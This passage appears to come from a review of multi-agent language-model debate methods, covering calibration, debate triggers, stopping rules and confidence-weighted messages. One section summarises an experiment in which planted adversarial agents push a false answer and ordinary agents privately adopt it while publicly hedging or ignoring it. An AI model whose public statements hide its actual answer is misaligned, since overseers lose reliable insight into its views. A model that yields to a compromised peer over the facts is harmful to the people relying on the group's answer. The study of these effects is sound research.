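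Averaged over the five tests, the expected calibration error of the vote shares fell from 18.0 points without communication to 14.6 after debate. Only the chain had a higher error than no communication, at 19.5 points. When agents voted independently, the vote share was often lower than the actual accuracy, so some extra agreement probably brought the two closer.

Communication made agents more likely to succeed or fail together. The correlation between two agents' correctness was about 0.35 without communication. Communicating in a chain raised it by 0.18, in a debate by 0.12, and through a hub by only 0.01. Sharing a model family added 0.10 and sharing a prompting style added 0.01, so giving copies of one model different roles did little to make their errors differ. The estimate for model family is uncertain, because leaving that factor out of the regression did not measurably worsen the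 fit.

These effects can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA, 32% of the agents that were right when working alone were wrong in the chain, and 9% of those that were wrong alone were right in it. Because far more agents started out wrong, accuracy still rose by 0.6 points. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that, among models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the pattern of connections did little to predict where a group's beliefs ended up. This finding is compatible with the study by Huang, Li and colleagues, in which the accuracy of the vote was also fairly stable across layouts, while the reliability of the vote share varied more.

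Their method, CAGE-CAL, estimates the chance that the group's answer is right by comparing the actual run with one in which the agents never communicated:

1. The same agents answer the same question independently.
2. The method builds a graph of each run, with one node per agent. A node records the agent's confidence and whether it backs the winning answer. A link records whether one agent could read the other, and how closely their successes and failures matched on the 20 most similar training questions. The graph also marks agents that share a model family, a prompting style or an answer.
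3. A neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers, h(T) for the run with communication and h(0) for the run without.
4. A final layer converts h(T), h(0), the difference h(T) − h(0) and a label for the test into a probability.

The network learns from questions with known answers. The table gives averages over all tests and layouts, with calibration error in points.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
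|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 0.728 |
| Vote share after recalibration | 7.0 | 0.726 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, the best earlier trained method | 7.1 | 0.735 |
| Graph of the actual run only | 7.0 | 0.813 |
| Graphs of both runs | 6.8 | 0.819 |
| Full CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 0.836 |

As with stated confidence, recalibration corrected the scale of the vote share but not how it ranked answers. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the graph of the actual run. Adding the comparison with independent agents, which gives the method its name, raised AUROC by only 0.006, less than the variation between repeated runs.

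The gain also depends heavily on the test. AUROC rose from DiscoUQ-LLM's 0.66 to 0.90 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on grade-school mathematics. This may be because similar training questions show what kind of task a question is, and so how hard it is.

CAGE-CAL worked nearly as well on a layout it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.822. Huang, Li and colleagues also used its scores to choose among the five layouts' answers to each question. This raised accuracy to 67.2%, from 65.2% with the best fixed layout, but it requires running all five layouts.

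### Combining confidence from before and after a debate

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* uses a simpler formula for two agents. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence c(0), reads the other's reasoning once, and then gives a second answer and a confidence c(1). A gate accepts the second answer only if confidence has risen enough:

logit c(1) − logit c(0) > τ, where logit c = log [ c / (1 − c) ].

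Otherwise, the agent's first answer stands. The method then combines the two remaining answers. If they match, it adds their logits. If they differ, it picks the more confident answer and subtracts the smaller logit from the larger. It multiplies the result by a discount w and converts it back to a probability.

With w = 1, the formula treats the agents as independent evidence, so two agents that agree with 80% confidence each give a combined confidence of 94%. Across 120 settings, the value of w that best fitted labelled validation data had a median of 0.65 and was below 1 in 118 settings. Using w = 0.65 lowers the combined confidence to 86%. When an agent with 80% confidence disagrees with one with 60% confidence, the same change in w lowers the combined confidence in the first agent's answer from 73% to 65%.

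The paper interprets the discount as a correction for evidence that the agents share. But the discount has the same mathematical form as a standard correction for overconfidence, so a value below 1 does not prove that shared evidence is the cause. When confidence was taken from the probability of the generated text, the discount cut calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

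The tests covered 30 pairs of open models on five benchmarks. Ranking was measured by the average accuracy of the answers a system keeps as it rejects more of the least confident ones. On this measure, the method beat the better single agent, ordinary debate, and debate held only when the agents disagreed. It beat the last of these by a median of just over 2 points. Combining the initial answers without a debate worked less well, as did using the gate without combining the answers. In this set-up, the debate therefore added useful information about which answers to trust.

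Ordinary debate did not reliably produce better answers than the better single agent. It lowered average scores by 3 to 8 points on four benchmarks and raised them by 4 on MMLU. The gated method's results ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4, so it avoided the large losses but missed part of the gain on MMLU.

### Private answers and public agreement

Both methods require a record of what the agents answered before they read each other's responses. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Believed but Not Said* why a system cannot recover this information from the discussion afterwards. They had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, and instructed zero, one or three of them to argue for the same false answer. After every round, each agent without this instruction also answered the question in a separate call that the others could not see. The experiment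 covered six models and 143 questions, chosen because a screening model usually answered them correctly and almost never gave the planted false answer.

| | Ordinary agents that privately gave the false answer at the end |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.6% |
| One adversary | 44.8% |
| Three adversaries | 60.5% |

Agents' errors were much less visible in the discussion than in their private answers. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but supported it publicly in 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message supported that answer 34% of the time, ignored it 37% of the time and hedged 21% of the time.

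Agents that still held the right answer often failed to defend it. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, endorsed it in 2.3%, and mostly ignored it or hedged in the rest. A system that counted public support for the false claim would therefore miss most of the agents that had switched, and one that relied on objections would often get none from agents that still held the right answer.

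Agents already held 88% of the false private answers before the round began. This limits how much the timing of the private question could have exaggerated the gap by capturing agents who changed their minds after speaking in that round. The labels came from another language model, which may have missed implicit support in the public messages, as Huang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking agents privately after the discussion does not restore independent votes either, because several matching answers may all come from one source. When Huang, Zou and colleagues specifically asked for the agent's own view, the share of false answers at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. The false answer also spread between ordinary agents. In a given round, an agent that had not yet adopted it had a 9% chance of doing so if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66% chance if at least five did.

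These rates were measured with persistent adversaries, and almost no agents adopted the false answer without them. The rates therefore show what a compromised agent or a poisoned source could do, not what happens in an ordinary debate. A model's initial accuracy also did not predict its resistance. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-120b and Tencent's HY3 each answered 85% correctly beforehand. With three adversaries, gpt-oss-120b ended with the false answer on 80% of those questions and HY3 on 25%.

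About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round, so a record that starts late would miss most of the original disagreement. The first round of a standard debate already provides independent answers without extra calls. In a chain or pipeline, getting an independent answer requires an additional call with the messages hidden.

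## When should agents start a discussion, and when should they stop?

Agents should start a discussion when it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one, which is usually true of only a minority of questions. Triggers designed to select these questions cut compute by half or more compared with debating every question, mostly with similar or slightly better accuracy, but they leave many confident wrong answers undiscussed. A system can usually end a discussion well before its maximum length with little loss of accuracy.

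### What a perfect trigger could gain

A trigger determines whether agents start a discussion. To measure the possible gain, *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared a single agent's answer with the result of a debate on every question in six tests. In each debate, one agent defends the initial answer, another challenges it, and a judge decides when to stop. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

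On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the single agent scored 76.6%. Debate corrected its answer on 11.9% of all questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6.6%, so debating every question gave 76.6 + 11.9 − 6.6 = 81.9%. A perfect trigger would start only the debates that correct an answer and would reach 76.6 + 11.9 = 88.5%. The last column of the table gives this perfect-trigger score for each test. OKVQA, VQA-v2 and ScienceQA contain questions about images.

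| | One agent | Debate corrects | Debate overturns | Debate on every question | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 6.9% | 4.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 19.1% | 14.0% | 76.4% | 90.4% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 81.0% | 86.7% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 89.4% | 93.9% |

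These figures are loose upper bounds, like the gain that Chen and colleagues calculated for pairs of models, because a perfect trigger also benefits from chance differences between attempts. With two independent attempts that are each right 80% of the time on every question, it would score 96%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that chance affects their debates too, since one run may correct an answer that another leaves wrong.

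### How iMAD chooses which questions to debate

iMAD tries to predict from a single response whether a debate is worth its cost:

1. One agent answers the question step by step. In the same response, it must argue against its own answer, then settle on a final answer and state its confidence in both sides.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the response. They include sentence complexity, readability, counts of nouns and verbs, hedges such as "maybe", contrast words such as "however", and the stated confidence. Eleven of them only record how the question begins, for example with "why".
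3. A small neural network converts the features into a score p between 0 and 1. A high score means that a debate is probably unnecessary.
4. If p is below 0.7, the agents debate. Otherwise, the initial answer stands.

The network learns from answers labelled right or wrong. The main part of its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−(1 − p)² log p for a right answer, and −2p² log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

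A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds about 3.7 to the training loss, while a right answer with a score of 0.1 adds about 1.9. Training therefore penalizes high scores for wrong answers most heavily, since they would lead the system to skip a debate that might have helped. Another term in the loss keeps the scores calibrated.

A third term uses a separate output, u, meant to measure hesitation in the wording. The paper describes this term as a penalty on wrong answers with a high p and a low u, but the printed formula, u², penalises a high u instead. Removing the term still lowered accuracy on VQA-v2 by 1.6 points.

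Fan and colleagues also tried training iMAD on labels that showed whether a debate had corrected the answer. This worked badly, partly because only 6% to 9% of the training cases were positive and partly because the result of each debate depends on chance. They therefore trained the final version to detect wrong answers, without information about which ones a debate can correct.

### What iMAD gains over debating everything

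The training questions came from two other datasets, so the six tests measure how well the classifier transfers to new questions. The comparison includes DOWN, a 2025 method that starts a debate when the model's confidence score falls below a cutoff.

| | MedQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.6% | 71.3% | 81.1% | 1,324 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 76.4% | 84.7% | 5,701 |
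| DOWN | 79.2% | 72.6% | 82.3% | 1,833 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 2,053 |

iMAD used 64% fewer tokens than debating every question. (The paper's headline saving of up to 92% is relative to a more expensive debate among five agents.) The average gain in accuracy comes mostly from GSM8K. On the other five tests, iMAD beat constant debate by only 0.4 points on average. With GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.0 as the base models, its lead on GSM8K shrank from 8.4 points to less than one.

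The 71.3% starting score on GSM8K also looks low. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.4% for the same model on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Some of the errors iMAD corrected may therefore come from how Fan and colleagues ran the test.

The comparison with DOWN is not quite even, because DOWN's cutoff is meant to be tuned on labelled questions from the task. Fan and colleagues fixed it at 0.8 to match iMAD, which gets no such questions. The result shows that one confidence cutoff does not transfer well between tasks. In some settings, confidence ranks answers no better than chance, so no cutoff would help.

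On MedQA, iMAD started a debate on 13.5% of questions. These debates corrected wrong answers on 7.1% of all questions and overturned right ones on 1.7%. It skipped debates that would have corrected another 4.8%, so it missed 40% of the possible corrections. The share it missed ranged from 15% on GSM8K to 53% on VQA-v2. It was 51% on MMLU, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident.

Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9% of iMAD's decisions were beneficial, with the highest share on OKVQA. This measure counts every skipped debate as beneficial unless the debate would have corrected the answer. A system that never debated would score 95.1% on OKVQA and 93.1% on MMLU, where iMAD scored 92.4%.

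iMAD's ability to separate the errors that debate could correct from those it could not is more impressive. On MedQA, it sent 60% of the correctable errors to debate, but only 9% of the others. Fan and colleagues explain that when a coherent argument supports a wrong answer, the response contains few signs of hesitation and the answer is hard to change through debate. Even so, the separation is surprisingly clean for a classifier whose training labels did not distinguish the two kinds of error, and other groups need to confirm it.

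### Debating only the least certain cases

*From Argument Components to Graphs* uses a simpler trigger, a confidence gate. The lead agent estimates the probabilities that one statement in an essay supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. If the top probability is 70% or lower, two agents argue for the two most likely labels and a judge decides.

| Pairs of statements | Number debated | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Net change |
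|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | +13 |
| Least certain 14% | 332 | 84 | 48 | +36 |
| The rest | 2,075 | 165 | 188 | −23 |

The last row is the difference between the other two. Debating the more certain pairs undid most of the gain from debating the uncertain ones, although it also produced 165 corrections that are lost when the gate is used.

The cutoff is hard to adjust finely. Raising it from 70% to 75% increased the share of debated pairs from 14% to 48%, because the agent gave hundreds of pairs a probability in that range. The macro F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found and weights each label equally, fell from 0.585 to 0.571. It was 0.562 with no debate and 0.561 with debate on every pair.

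Some of the gain probably came from using a stronger model as the judge. The lead agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.578 on its own. There is no significance test for the remaining lead of 0.007, and the 70% cutoff was the best of several compared on the same test questions.

### Consulting one peer at a time

Yoa and colleagues start from two theoretical results that seem to conflict. The first is that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of its peers, reading their answers doesn't change that belief on average. The second comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which proves that debate beats an initial majority vote if at least one agent starts with reasoning that points to the right answer. This proof assumes that the agents' responses are independent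 evidence, which isn't true when agents share errors. Yoa and colleagues conclude that a system should hold discussions only where a peer is likely to add something the agent lacks.

Their method, LASE, makes one agent the leader and measures its uncertainty from the tokens of its final answer. It counts the leader as uncertain if the model gave any of these tokens a low probability, or if it spread its probability widely over the alternatives at any point (high entropy). The procedure has up to four stages:

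1. The leader answers alone.
2. If it is uncertain, a peer attacks the solution and the leader revises it.
3. If it is still uncertain, another peer offers hints and the leader revises again.
4. If that fails too, a peer in the role of an expert can point out what the leader is missing.

The discussion stops as soon as the leader is no longer uncertain, so the same signal starts and ends it. The system instructs peers not to state an answer, which makes it harder for the leader to copy a wrong one.

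On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the gain depended heavily on the model:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens per question | GPT-4.1-mini | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate on every question | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

LASE was about as accurate as a vote on this test, at roughly a quarter of the cost or less. With GPT-4.1-mini, it started discussions on 22.6% of the questions (about 113) and got six more right than the single agent. Stricter cutoffs raised the share of questions discussed to 42.8% but added only four or five more right answers, so most of the extra discussions brought no benefit.

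### What the LASE theorem assumes

Yoa and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy of LASE:

accuracy of LASE ≥ accuracy of the leader alone + P(U = 1) × ρ × δ.

Here P(U = 1) is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain. On those questions, ρ is a lower limit on the chance that a peer's message points to the right answer, and δ is the minimum amount by which such a message raises the leader's accuracy. For example, if the leader is uncertain on 20% of questions, half of its consultations bring a message that points to the right answer, and each such message raises its chance of being right by 30 percentage points, then overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points.

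The paper also assumes that accuracy never rises as measured uncertainty rises, and checks this on 2,000 answers to MATH-500 from the two models. When the lowest token probability in an answer was at least 0.99, 85.5% of answers were right, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.50. At the highest entropy, accuracy was 30.4%. The assumption holds well on this test, but these figures don't show whether it holds on others, such as questions about common misconceptions.

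However, the proof does not use this assumption. It assumes instead that useful messages help, and that without one the leader does no worse than it would alone. If both assumptions held for randomly chosen questions, a trigger that fired at random would have the same guarantee. The second assumption is doubtful because wrong peers often overturned right answers in the earlier experiments, although peers that withhold their answers may do less harm. The theorem therefore shows that selective discussion helps if discussion helps on the selected questions, and only an experiment can establish whether it does.

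### Starting from agreement between two models

A system can also trigger a discussion without any confidence score. In Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, two different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, answer independently. If they agree, the system accepts their answer. If they disagree, they read and criticise each other's reasoning until they agree or one of three things happens:

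- They swap answers twice in a row, for example from A and B to B and A and back.
- They both keep their different answers for two rounds in a row.
- They reach the maximum number of rounds, which was four in the main tests.

The system then has additional agents vote. Some answer from scratch, and the rest answer after reading a summary of the debate. If the agents that answer from scratch all agree, their votes count for more.

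On MMLU, most questions never reached a debate:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the two models | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by additional agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Across six tests, HCP-MAD averaged 82.5% accuracy and used 2,137 tokens per question, while DOWN, with the same two models, averaged 80.1% and used 2,638. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two different models with copies of one, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8% on MMLU and from 54.0% to 48.0% on GPQA-Diamond. This fits the evidence that shared errors make early agreement misleading, but the change also removed one model's knowledge, so less reliable agreement may explain only part of the drop.

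The value of the debate stage depended on the test. Sending every disagreement straight to a vote lowered accuracy on MMLU to 83.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, the debate stage changed the score by one question in 198 and used two thirds more tokens than a direct vote.

### When to end a discussion

In HCP-MAD, longer debates did not reliably improve answers. Raising the limit from two rounds to six changed accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 points and lowered it on GPQA-Diamond from 55% to 50%. Stopping when the agents swapped answers or stayed deadlocked cut token use on MMLU by 28%, with no loss of accuracy. These rules use only the agents' answers, so a running system can apply them.

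Hu, Tan and colleagues propose a statistical rule for groups of judges, models that assess other models' outputs. Seven copies of one model debate each case for up to ten rounds. After each round, the method counts how many of the seven are right on each case and fits a curve to these counts. The curve is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, so it can have one peak for cases that most judges get right and another for cases that most get wrong. The method then calculates

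D(t) = the largest value of | F(t, a) − F(t−1, a) | over all a,

where F(t, a) is the estimated probability, after round t, that a judge's accuracy is at most a. The debate stops once D(t) has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

In 22 combinations of model and test, the rule stopped the debate after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after all ten. But counting the judges who are correct requires an answer key, and the curve describes a whole set of cases. A designer could use the rule on labelled cases to choose a fixed number of rounds in advance, but a running system cannot use it in this form to decide when to end a particular debate. The system would have to track something it can observe, such as how many judges agree. Agreement could be misleading, because the judges in these experiments soon tended to be either all correct or all wrong.

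A stopping rule also cannot correct the mistake of starting a debate when a majority vote would have been more accurate. Debate did better than the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations and worse in six. With Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, the vote scored 81.8% and the full debate 74.0%. The stopping rule from Hu and colleagues ended that debate after seven rounds, when accuracy had already fallen to 73.7%.

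### Wrong answers that never reach a discussion

Each trigger depends on different information and misses different errors.

| Trigger | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| iMAD | Labelled answers to train a classifier for each base model | 65% of the wrong initial answers on MedQA |
| DOWN | A confidence score, and labelled answers to set the cutoff | Confident errors; on OKVQA it did no better than one agent |
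| Gate for argument relations | Stated probabilities, and labelled pairs to set the cutoff | 165 of the 249 corrections that full debate made |
| LASE | Token probabilities, which not every provider supplies | The 14.5% of its most confident MATH-500 answers that were wrong |
| HCP-MAD | A second, different model | The 7.8% of agreed answers on MMLU that were wrong |

Even a small error rate among the accepted answers can add up. On MMLU, HCP-MAD accepted so many answers at the initial agreement that the wrong ones made up nearly half of its final errors.

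Sending these questions to discussion through a better trigger could correct some of the errors, but most would remain. When Liu and colleagues made the two models debate even after they had agreed, accuracy on MMLU rose by only 0.06 points while token use doubled, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by 2.5 points. Debate would have corrected fewer than a third of the wrong MedQA answers that iMAD left undiscussed. Yoa and colleagues found that a leader confident in a wrong answer tends to resist criticism, and that peers running on the same model often share its mistake.

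## Which peer messages should each agent see, and should they carry confidence scores?

Agents tend to benefit from messages that challenge their answer, especially comments on a specific step of their reasoning. Confidence scores improved debates between two different models by 3 to 4 points on average, but helped little when copies of one small model debated each other. Most of these gains are relative to ordinary debate. Few studies compare choosing which messages each agent sees with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute, so it is less clear that choosing messages works better than voting.

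### Adding confidence scores to messages

Two early systems attached a score to each message. ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) prompts agents for their confidence and applies one fixed correction to the number they report. DebUnc (Yoffe and colleagues, 2024) also gives each answer a score that other agents can read.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, compared several kinds of score in a system called ConfMAD. Two different models debate, GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4:

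1. Each model answers alone and receives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The model either states the score itself, or the system calculates it from the probability of the words in the answer.
2. The system corrects the score, using labelled questions from the same dataset. The most successful correction, Platt scaling, replaces a raw score s with σ(As + B). Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and A and B are the values that best fit the labelled questions.
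3. For two rounds, the models take turns reading the whole exchange and answering again. The prompt tells them to pay special attention to the scores.
4. If they still disagree at the end, the answer with the higher score wins.

ConfMAD's baseline is the same debate without confidence scores, in which a coin flip settles any final disagreement. ConfMAD therefore changes both what the models read and how the system picks its answer. With stated confidence and Platt scaling, it beat the baseline by 2.9 to 4.8 points across four tests and both pairs of models.

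Most of the gain came during the debate, because each model's final accuracy was 3.3 points higher on average when the models could read the scores. Picking the more confident model's answer added only about 0.7 points over picking one at random. Lin and Hooi conclude that scores encourage deeper reasoning, but the same figures would appear if the less confident model copied the other one.

The next table shows their results averaged over the four tests and both pairs. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its score band. Temperature scaling adjusts how sharply a model's probabilities favour its top choice.

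| Scores in the debate | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Raw | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Histogram binning | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| Temperature scaling | – | 75.7% |
| Platt scaling | 76.3% | 76.0% |

Raw confidence scores alone produced more than half of the gain. Platt scaling added 1 to 2 points on average, mostly in a few combinations of models and tests. On MATH, raw scores did about as well as scaled ones or slightly better. Histogram binning made stated confidence less useful than the raw scores.

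Jiang and colleagues found in their audit that correcting one model's confidence scores hardly changes how the scores rank its answers. With two models, however, a correction can change which one appears more confident. Lin and Hooi studied MMLU debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, looking at cases where one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. With raw token probabilities, the right model had the higher score in 61% of these cases before the debate but only 27% after one round. With Platt scaling, the shares were 67% before and 57% after, and final accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 80.1% with raw probabilities.

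Scores helped much less in groups made of copies of one model. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran debates among four agents and added an uncorrected score to every message, based on the probability of the answer's tokens. The scores changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points across four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of one model don't differ in expertise, so the scores couldn't reveal which agent was more expert, and this may explain part of the contrast with ConfMAD. The models were also much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B and may have made less use of the scores.

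### Training agents to use confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need to learn how to use their peers' confidence scores as well as how to state their own. They start from a model of debate by Choi and colleagues (2025), which explains why ordinary debate often fails to beat a majority vote. In this model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself.

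For example, suppose three agents each have two counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so each has a 50% chance of being right. On average, 1.5 of their three answers will be right. Each agent's expected share for the right answer is then

(2 + 1.5) / (4 + 3) = 50%.

The belief stays the same on average, which is one of the two results that Yoa and colleagues started from.

Zhu and colleagues argue that weighting answers by confidence can break this pattern and move beliefs towards the right answer. In the example, giving right answers a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones a weight of 1 would raise the average belief in the right answer to about 54%, while swapping the weights would lower it to about 46%. Weighting therefore helps only if confidence is higher for right answers. For some models it is not, as Jiang and colleagues found with Gemma on mathematics.

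To make confidence more reliable, Zhu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives a numerical reward for its outputs. Apart from scaling constants, the reward for stating confidence w is

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w),

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns −0.11, while a wrong one at 90% earns −2.30 and a wrong one at 50% earns −0.69. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns the highest average reward by reporting 70%.

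During the debate, the agent also earns a reward for answering correctly after reading its peers' answers and scores, so it can learn how much to trust those scores. It could not learn this from a correction applied after training. The method requires labelled questions and access to the model's weights, so designers who can only prompt the model cannot use it.

Their other change is to sample more initial answers than the system needs and keep a subset with as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it can also weaken a correct majority. Suppose nine samples contain A seven times, B once and C once, and the system needs three. A random choice would give A a majority 92% of the time, but the diverse choice is always A, B and C, which is a three-way tie.

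Zhu and colleagues prove that diverse selection cannot lower the chance of success, provided that having more different answers never makes success less likely. The example shows why this assumption may fail when A is right. The extra samples also use more tokens, so the natural comparison is a majority vote over the whole pool.

Zhu and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six question-answering benchmarks.

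### Filtering out repeated messages

A system can also use confidence to remove messages. In one version of MAD-M², a masking method by Tian and colleagues (2026), agents read only the half of the messages to which the model assigns the highest probability. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this version, it did worse than ordinary debate with three of their four models. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 68.9% to 61.4%.

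Nguyen and colleagues filter for disagreement instead. Their method, DAR, works as follows in each round of debate:

1. The system attaches the token-probability score to each message and tells the agents which answer won the previous vote.
2. Another copy of a language model reads all the messages and lists the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority.
3. The agents receive those messages word for word. If the filter selects none, they receive all of them.

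Removing repeated majority messages mainly hides how many agents support the majority's answer and how they argue for it. Agents can still see the answer itself because the prompt includes the last vote.

To explain why repeated messages add little, Nguyen and colleagues treat each message as a noisy estimate of the truth. If N estimates are equally reliable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

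N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.35, about what Huang, Li and colleagues measured between the successes of agents that had not communicated, four agents are worth 2.0 independent ones and eight are worth only 2.3.

The formula shows that similar messages add little information, but not that dissenting ones are right. It assumes that all messages are equally reliable, but a filter that favours disagreement keeps an unrepresentative sample. If the majority is usually right, most dissenting messages will be wrong. Removing messages helps only when enough of them are harmful, and this filter does not estimate which ones are.

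The table gives average accuracy on six tests, including arithmetic, formal logic and medical questions. Each group had four agents, and the vote used their initial answers.

| Model | One agent | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
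| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

DAR beat the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points, but the comparison favours the debate methods. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate method, and a running system could not identify which round was better. The vote scores also varied between experiments. In a second set of runs, in which each agent could read only some of its peers' messages, Qwen2.5-1.5B's vote on GSM8K scored 60.4%, compared with 49.4% in the first set. The communication pattern cannot affect a vote on initial answers, so the 11-point difference must have another cause. The smaller gains in the table could come from the same kind of variation.

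An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, suggests that disagreement was only part of the reason for the gain. It covered arithmetic and formal logic with the two Qwen models. These are the averages of the four results:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 45.6% |
| Filter keeps the most similar answers | 54.8% |
| Filter keeps the most certain answers | 54.6% |
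| A fixed rule removes duplicate final answers | 55.0% |
| DAR without the last vote | 56.1% |
| DAR without confidence scores | 57.5% |
| Full DAR | 58.5% |

Keeping the most similar messages, the opposite of what DAR intends, still produced about 9 of the 13 points DAR gained over debate. One unusually low debate score, 46.3% for Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, inflates both gains. Without that model-task pair, keeping similar messages still produces more than half of the improvement. Removing the confidence scores reduced the gain by only one point, consistent with their small effect when Nguyen and colleagues added them to ordinary debate.

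With four agents, the filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an average of 3.7 or 3.8 of the four messages, so it could have changed only a small part of what the agents read. With eight agents, the filters removed 23% to 32% of the messages. Overall, the method increased running time by 3% to 14% because the filter needs a separate call.

### Choosing who criticises whom

In *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a program decides which agents criticise each other in each round. Five agents debate for five rounds, and each receives critiques from two peers per round. The total of ten critiques per round is half the number needed for every agent to criticise every other. A critic reads its target's answer and reasoning and looks for the first wrong step. Agents rate their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 5.

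The program compares possible assignments of critics to targets and gives each a score:

S = 0.4T − 0.7I − 0.7L.

- **T** is the share of critiques that go from an agent with confidence 4 or 5 to one with confidence 3 or below that has a different answer.
- **I** is the critics' average past influence, with each critic counted once for every critique it writes. All agents start with an influence of 0. After each round, an agent's new influence is half its old value plus half the share of its critiques that the targets accepted.
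- **L** is a penalty for critics with low confidence.

The program then draws one assignment at random, with better scores more likely to win.

For a critic with confidence c, the penalty before averaging is

max(0, 3 − c).

It is 2 for confidence 1, 1 for confidence 2, and 0 for anything higher. L adds this penalty over the ten critiques and divides by 20, the largest possible total. In the paper's worked example, an agent with confidence 2 writes one critique and all the other critics have confidence 3 or 4. The formula gives L = 1/20 = 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If that agent had confidence 1 and wrote four critiques, L would be 8/20 = 0.4 and the score would fall by 0.28. (The paper prints 0.09 for its example, which does not follow from the formula.)

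Feng and colleagues emphasise that the penalty screens out doubtful critics without favouring the most confident one. This is true of L, but T rewards critics with confidence 4 or 5. Critics' confidence averaged about 4.1 in PEAR, compared with about 3.4 in the other debates.

The influence term penalizes agents that have already persuaded many others. If an agent writes four critiques that all meet the conditions for T, they add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to its score. If the targets accepted all its critiques in the first round, its influence is 0.5, and the penalty for four more critiques is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. After two such rounds, the penalty is 0.21, which exceeds the 0.16 reward. This limits the damage a persuasive wrong agent can do, but it also holds back an agent that persuaded the others because it was right.

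On samples of 100 or 200 questions from four tests, PEAR averaged 74.8% across six models. All-to-all debate averaged 69.0%, as did a version that chose the same number of critics at random. Reducing the number of critics did not help by itself, so the gain came from choosing them. PEAR also improved both kinds of revision with the open models:

| | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions |
|---|---|---|
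| All-to-all debate | 11.8% | 32.6% |
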